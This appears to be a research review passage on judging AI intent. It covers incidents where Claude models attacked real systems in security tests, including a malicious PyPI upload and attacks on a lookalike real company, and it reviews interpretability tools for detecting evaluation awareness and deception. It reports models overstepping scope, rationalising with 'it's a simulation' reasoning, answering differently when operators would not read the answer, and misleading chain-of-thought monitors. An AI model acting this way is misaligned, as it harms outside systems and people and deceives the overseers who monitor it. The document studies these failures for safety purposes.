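Such experiments can go wrong in several ways. Removing one motive may have no effect because another is strong enough by itself. In the email experiment, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed other motives. An edit may also leave traces of what it should have removed, or accidentally change something else.

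### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test asked a model to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. News coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the explanation that the model had believed it was in a simulation.

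In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, adding a fourth incident and withdrawing that explanation. The company had inferred the model's beliefs from its chain of thought, and now considers that a mistake.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could recognise evidence against this, the researchers showed other copies of the model each result from the transcript separately. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified such evidence in its chain of thought only three times, or about 1% of the time.

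Anthropic attributes the difference to biased reasoning. Part of the difference may have been reasonable, because the original run's instructions stated that there was no internet access, and the copies did not get those instructions. But the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence for this accumulated. When Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked about this possibility, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers soon after deciding to upload the package, but in close to zero by the time it published the package.

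The model's answers also depended on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. In some cases where it admitted a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

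The strongest evidence comes from resampling, or rerunning the model many times from one point in an edited transcript. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. The table compares this result with similar experiments on the models from two of the other incidents. The percentages can't be compared between models because the researchers counted different actions over different lengths of time.

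| Model | What the researchers changed | Runs in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
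| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 0% |

Mythos 5 often wrote that the system might be real and went on anyway, so an honest mistake about the facts does not explain its behaviour. Complete indifference to real harm doesn't explain it either, because an outright statement that the system was real stopped the upload. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs. Weaker signs may not have stopped it because they all left room to argue that the system was simulated.

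The model's own recent turns also affected whether it stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of runs. When one of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This weakens the reassurance that people can simply tell a compliant model what to do, and is consistent with the model tending to continue whatever it has been doing. However, the edited transcripts still contained hours of earlier misbehaviour, so the experiment cannot show how the model would have responded to the same reminder at the start.

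A model's statement that its environment is simulated may itself be a learned pattern. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks its models may have become biased towards that conclusion when they are unsure. Mythos 5 used this conclusion to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. The rate fell during training, and Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning.

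Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and its reasoning openly described the website as real, but it assumed that it had permission. When researchers asked about this, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had none. It therefore responded to evidence about permission, not to more evidence that the company was real. The model was mistaken about its authority but also reckless, since it questioned that authority in only 1.5% of reruns.

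A single transcript can mislead an evaluator about a model's judgement. In the original run, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but when researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always took that option within four turns of losing its intended target. Part of the original behaviour may therefore have come from having no approved way to give up.

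Anthropic concludes that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and reports no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The finding is still serious, because biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even without a hidden plan. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when the researchers removed the chain.

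### Replaying the incidents in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in this incident had internet access by design. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports 19 unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no resulting harm, and a developer who received malicious code refused it.

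Anthropic then built a simulated security test that reproduced behaviour from this incident and from its own. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to draw out harmful acts. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat everything around it as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but argued that the people it met were bots or actors. Both patterns would fit a simple version of the role-play explanation, in which a model does harm only when it thinks nobody real is involved. A model whose reasoning is biased towards continuing would also come to believe that nobody real is involved. Anthropic suspects this bias here too, though it did not repeat its detailed follow-up tests on these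 runs.

The two newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so their harmful acts are weak evidence of what they would do to a real target. The auditor's efforts probably also raised the rates above what a fixed test would give. A model that recognises a test might instead behave better than it does in real use, so a replay can either overstate or understate the harm a model would do there.

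### Can activations reveal an unspoken suspicion?

If a model suspects a test without mentioning it, its text won't help an evaluator. Anthropic has tried to find such suspicions with natural language autoencoders, the method that also detected Claude's plan to end a couplet on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They make two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a short description z of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

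error = average of |h − reconstruction from z|²

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so training favours informative descriptions. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. The finished descriptions still contain made-up claims. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

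The method can help distinguish planned deception from something less deliberate. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like lying about the tool. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

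The best-known result concerns evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The paper gives reasons to treat these figures with care. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. If the 50 descriptions were independent and each had a 0.6% chance of doing so, the rate for whole transcripts would already be

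1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

So the 26% doesn't measure how confident the model was that it was being tested, or how much of the time it had the idea in mind. The comparison with chat conversations is also generous. In internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, so the model may have recognised a familiar type of problem rather than suspected that someone was checking its behaviour.

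The researchers have better evidence that the measure responds to a model's awareness of being tested. The measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations. The measure can therefore show which of two tests looks more artificial to a model, even if the absolute numbers mean little. But it can miss awareness that the model has put into words. In a blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the text contained, because few sampled tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

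The readings only weakly supported the idea that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions in the transcript, and in 44 of those (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The method is known to produce false descriptions, and it is hard to tell how many of the 44 are genuine without a comparable rate from a true simulation.

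The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 4% of them, the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalising or justifying. But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so a phrase such as "building a justification" may just describe the text. Anthropic calls the activation evidence inconclusive on its own.

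### Do these readings help to predict behaviour?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test tools that read activations. They built an automated system called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

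1. Run a model 30 times on each of many prompts.
2. Have another model look through the responses for unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent investigate each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one example, the proposed explanation for a coding error by the model Gemma was that some parameter names were misleading. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and CHIVE can check this by running the model with the new names. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and do not assume that the written explanations are true.

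They then gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five requests to a tool that read the original model's activations. None of the three tools they tried, including natural language autoencoders, led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictors and many settings.

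The tools helped in some cases, including the one about parameter names, but misled the predictor in others. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never contained a claim that one caused the other.

The readings of Mythos 5 still have some value despite this result. CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and a model may represent a complicated deception more distinctly. Anthropic's researchers were also asking what the model represented about its environment rather than which edit would change its actions. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims usually imply a prediction about the model's behaviour. Learning that a model considered an action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the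 action had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

Two Qwen models learned from CHIVE's experiments to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had included no hints. This suggests that researchers could also question a model about its motives by asking how an edit would change its behaviour. They can check that prediction by making the edit, but they have no such check for a stated motive.

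### Four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Suppose that an agent deletes a log of its own errors and writes that it is clearing temporary files.

The phrase itself is the weakest evidence. "Clearing temporary files" is a common phrase to write when deleting something, so the agent might write it whatever caused the deletion. An incriminating phrase such as "nobody must see this" is also weak evidence, because it is common in fiction. Either phrase is a good reason to investigate, but neither is enough to show whether the agent intended the deletion.

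A pattern that holds across rewordings is better evidence. The evaluator can rename the files, rephrase the request and change the setting, then run the agent many times. If the agent still deletes the log in most versions, the deletion doesn't depend on one particular prompt. It could still be a harmless habit, because an agent that has learned to tidy up after every task would be just as consistent.

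An evaluator can separate the habit from an attempt to hide the errors by varying what the deletion would achieve. In one version the log is the only record, and in another the supervisor already has a copy. An agent that is tidying up should delete the log equally often in both, while one that is hiding its errors should delete it less often when the supervisor has a copy. Finding no difference would prove little, because the agent may not have noticed the copy or believed it was there. A clear difference would be strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on what the deletion achieves, though training could have taught it to delete unread logs without representing what the supervisor knows.

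The strongest evidence of intent is a confirmed internal cause. The researchers would have to find that, before deleting the log, the agent had a representation of the supervisor not learning about the errors. Changing that representation should stop the agent from deleting the log but not from clearing other files, and an unrelated change of the same strength should not stop the deletion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this in a much simpler case. Asked for an odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an even one when its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of one activation, converted the difference back into activations and added it at that activation's token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. Even this result was fragile, because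 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear on the public version of the model.

Long transcripts make it harder to know where to intervene. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, propose keeping the model's response fixed while changing the prompt. They train a small module to edit the activations under the original prompt until the next-token distributions match those under the changed one. Researchers can then directly test the places where the edits matter most by copying activations from one run into another. Anthropic's tools read Mythos 5's activations but did not change them, so the PyPI incident still lacks this kind of evidence.
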